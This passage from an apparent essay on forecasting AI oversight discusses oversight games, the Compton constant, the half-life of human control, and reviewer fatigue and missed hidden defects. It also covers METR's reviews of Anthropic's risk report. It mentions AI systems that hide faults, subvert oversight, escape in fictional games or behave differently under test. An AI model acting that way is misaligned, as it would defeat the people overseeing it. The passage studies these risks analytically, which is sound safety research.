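In another example, from Xu's own research, two leading models reviewed an earlier version of the test and approved all 40 of its topics. A simple statistical check then found that 25 of 28 comparable cases contained a pattern that could give away the answer. Correcting this flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings.

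People show a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a hidden defect but still passed the checks, and sometimes it visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misread it.

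Each participant encountered all three kinds of result, so differences in skill between people don't explain the pattern. Hidden defects are harder to find, which matters for a forecast because the same supervisor, with the same agent, can go from usually succeeding to often failing depending on how a fault appears.

Before that experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then letting it run once it seemed to be doing well. Others skipped checks when short of time. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If this is typical, a system's good record can make supervision worse, and two equally capable systems could face different levels of scrutiny because one had recently failed in public.

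Workload may matter in the same way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the review of 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer's reliability had fallen less by the time they arrived.

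As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part, so the percentages mean little. But if reviewers do tire in roughly this way, a forecast needs the number of reviews per day as well as the gap, and two companies with the same models could have quite different results.

Capability still matters, since stronger Guards usually did better in the oversight games when the rules and prompts were fixed. But a curve fitted under one set of conditions may be of little use for predicting results under another, and instructions, evidence and workload can all change much faster than a model's rating.

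### The Compton constant and the half-life of control

Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a superhuman AI system escapes human control, which is the number a complete forecast would produce. The name refers to a story, which they call apocryphal, about the physicist Arthur Compton. He and his colleagues supposedly calculated a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he then supported the test of July 1945. Engels and colleagues suggest that their chain formula could estimate the constant if the fitted lines came from much more realistic games.

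The constant covers one attempt at oversight. If attempts recur at regular intervals, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control is

chance of keeping control = (1 − p)^(time / interval)

where p is the chance of failure in each attempt. The half-life is the time after which this chance has fallen to 50%:

half-life = interval × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure chance per attempt | Half-life with yearly attempts | Half-life with monthly attempts | Chance of control after 10 yearly attempts |
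|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 35% |
| 1% | 69 years | 5.7 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | about 580 years | 99.9% |

If oversight has a small probability p of failing at each dangerous attempt, the half-life of control is about 0.69 times the interval between attempts, divided by p. Making failure ten times less likely therefore extends control about as much as making dangerous attempts ten times less frequent. Engels and colleagues point out that policy may be able to make such attempts much less frequent.

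The formula assumes that p stays constant, which is unlikely if the gap keeps changing. If p is 1% in the first year and doubles every year, the chance of still having control falls below 50% in the sixth year instead of the 69th. A half-life is useful for expressing a constant risk, but one calculated from today's risk can be far too long if the risk is growing.

Using the average value of p when p is uncertain can also give the wrong answer. If p is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the average is 10%, for which the table gives a 35% chance of control after ten years. The correct chance is 55%, because there is no risk in half of the cases. Many doubts about oversight are of this kind, since a method may work on every system in a generation or on none.

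### What counts as an occasion

Counting the attempts is at least as hard as estimating p, because an attempt could be the training of a new model, a week of its use inside a company or a single action. The smaller the unit, the more attempts there are, and the smaller p has to be to keep the total risk low. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week. If each record were an independent attempt with a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 41%. No experiment with oversight games could measure a probability as small as 1 in 10 million.

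The number of occasions for review will probably grow as AI systems do more of the research at AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect automated researchers to produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, and each decision may have higher stakes if progress speeds up. But more capable systems might make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for review.

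Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight, and recheck past work for what reviewers missed. The records would give a count of occasions and an observed failure rate. They would miss failures that nobody noticed, but they would come from the same systems and reviewers that the forecast covers.

### For and against a single number

Other dangerous technologies have numerical risk limits. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. With such a limit, regulators can reject a design, engineers can see which part contributes most to the risk, and people who disagree have to say where. Engels and colleagues also list expert opinions on the chance of losing control of superhuman AI. Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Dario Amodei puts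 it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome.

Max Tegmark, who worked on the oversight games, has called on companies to calculate the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told reporters, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He hopes a shared method would create political pressure to act on the results.

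Small probabilities matter when the loss is large. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Almost anyone would refuse. Calling the risk "low" would hide the information the passenger needs, because "low" also describes the far smaller risk that most people accept on an ordinary taxi ride.

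The analogy with aircraft and reactors is weaker for estimating the chance of failure. Showing directly that a reactor meets its limit would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, so engineers combine the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Unlike a pump, an AI system can look for the weakest point in a safety system, its design can change every few months, and it may behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

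The oversight games are also least informative about the low failure rates that a safety limit would require. Under the Elo formula, a Guard that fails once in 10,000 games is rated 1,600 game points above the Houdini. The wargame had 50 games per pair, so even a Guard that won all 50 would have shown only that its failure rate was probably below 6%. The low end of the curve, where oversight is safe, is therefore extrapolated as much as the high end.

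Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

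PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, which is close to the failure rates calculated for the code game and the wargame at a 400-point gap. If the figure comes from those games, it depends on a simple fault-hiding exercise or on a language model's judgment of a fictional escape, and few readers of the headline would know that.

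A rough number can still be useful for comparing forms of oversight. If one fails 5% of the time and another fails 20% in the same test against the same systems, a developer has a reason to prefer the first, even though neither figure is the chance of losing control. The case for publishing a Compton constant today is much weaker, because its errors could easily be larger than the differences people would use it to settle.

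### Judging risk without a curve

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how evaluators currently reach a judgment. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, based on claims with verbal probabilities. For example, it called strong hidden capabilities "unlikely" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It considered safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

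Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk.

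This reasoning is about whether a system could cause a catastrophe at all, which depends more on the system's capabilities and the obstacles it faces than on its supervisor's rating. It therefore doesn't need a curve relating capability gap to failure. A weak supervisor may be good enough for a system that can't do much harm.

But such a judgment becomes outdated as capabilities grow, and it doesn't include an estimate of when that will happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

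Verbal probabilities also become more ambiguous when combined. If misalignment is "very unlikely" and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain it, those phrases could mean 5% and 60%, which makes the chance of uncontained misalignment 2%. They could also mean 1% and 75%, which makes it 0.25%, one eighth as high. Both readings are reasonable, and a policy might treat the two risks very differently.

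METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists establishing scaling laws for automated monitors among its aims. A curve for a particular monitor, tested on the kinds of misbehaviour it is supposed to catch, could support one step in an argument like Anthropic's. This use is more modest than forecasting the loss of control, and easier to test.

### A fair test of the curves

Researchers could test whether the curves can forecast anything by fitting them to older models, predicting the results of newer ones, and scoring the predictions. A good fit to models already in the data isn't enough, because a flexible curve can match past results and still predict the next generation poorly.

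The existing win rates may allow a small version of this test. The ten weakest of Engels and colleagues' 14 models span 152 Arena points. The test would fit the lines on those ten and predict the games involving the four strongest, which extends the range from 152 points to 274, a factor of 1.8. Going from 274 points to 400 is a factor of only about 1.5. There would be little reason to trust the lines at 400 points if they failed this test, and passing would give them only modest support because three of the four strongest models come from one family.

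A full test should separate models by release date, because new training methods appear over time. A curve fitted before the reasoning models of 2024, for example, would have had to extend to systems that work differently. Before any games are played, the researchers should fix the rules, the prompts and how much each side prepares, then publish a predicted failure rate for every pairing, including those of old supervisors with new systems, where the gaps are largest.

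The usual measure for such predictions is the Brier score, the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if oversight failed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If oversight actually fails 30% of the time, a forecaster who predicts 30% scores 0.21 on average. One who predicts 10% scores 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time.

The curve should therefore have to predict oversight failure better than simple alternatives do. One is to predict that newer systems will defeat oversight as often as older ones did. Another is to ignore the gap and use only the conditions of the test, such as whether faults are visible, what the supervisor's instructions contain and how many cases it must review. If those conditions predict failure better than the gap does, research on forecasting should start with them.

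The researchers should also report the score separately for large gaps and for rare failures. Most games will probably be between models of similar strength, so an overall average could look good even if the curve fails at large gaps, where a forecast is most needed. Measuring rare failures would take thousands of trials per pairing, which is practical for a code-review task that a computer can score but not for one that needs human experts.

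One successful forecast would not settle whether the curves can predict oversight failure. Models released at about the same time have similar training and make similar mistakes, so testing a whole generation is closer to running one test than dozens. At the present pace of releases, a few years of published predictions could provide several such tests. But these tests would cover only systems whose failures people can recognise and count, and the most important forecast is about systems whose failures people may no longer be able to recognise or count.
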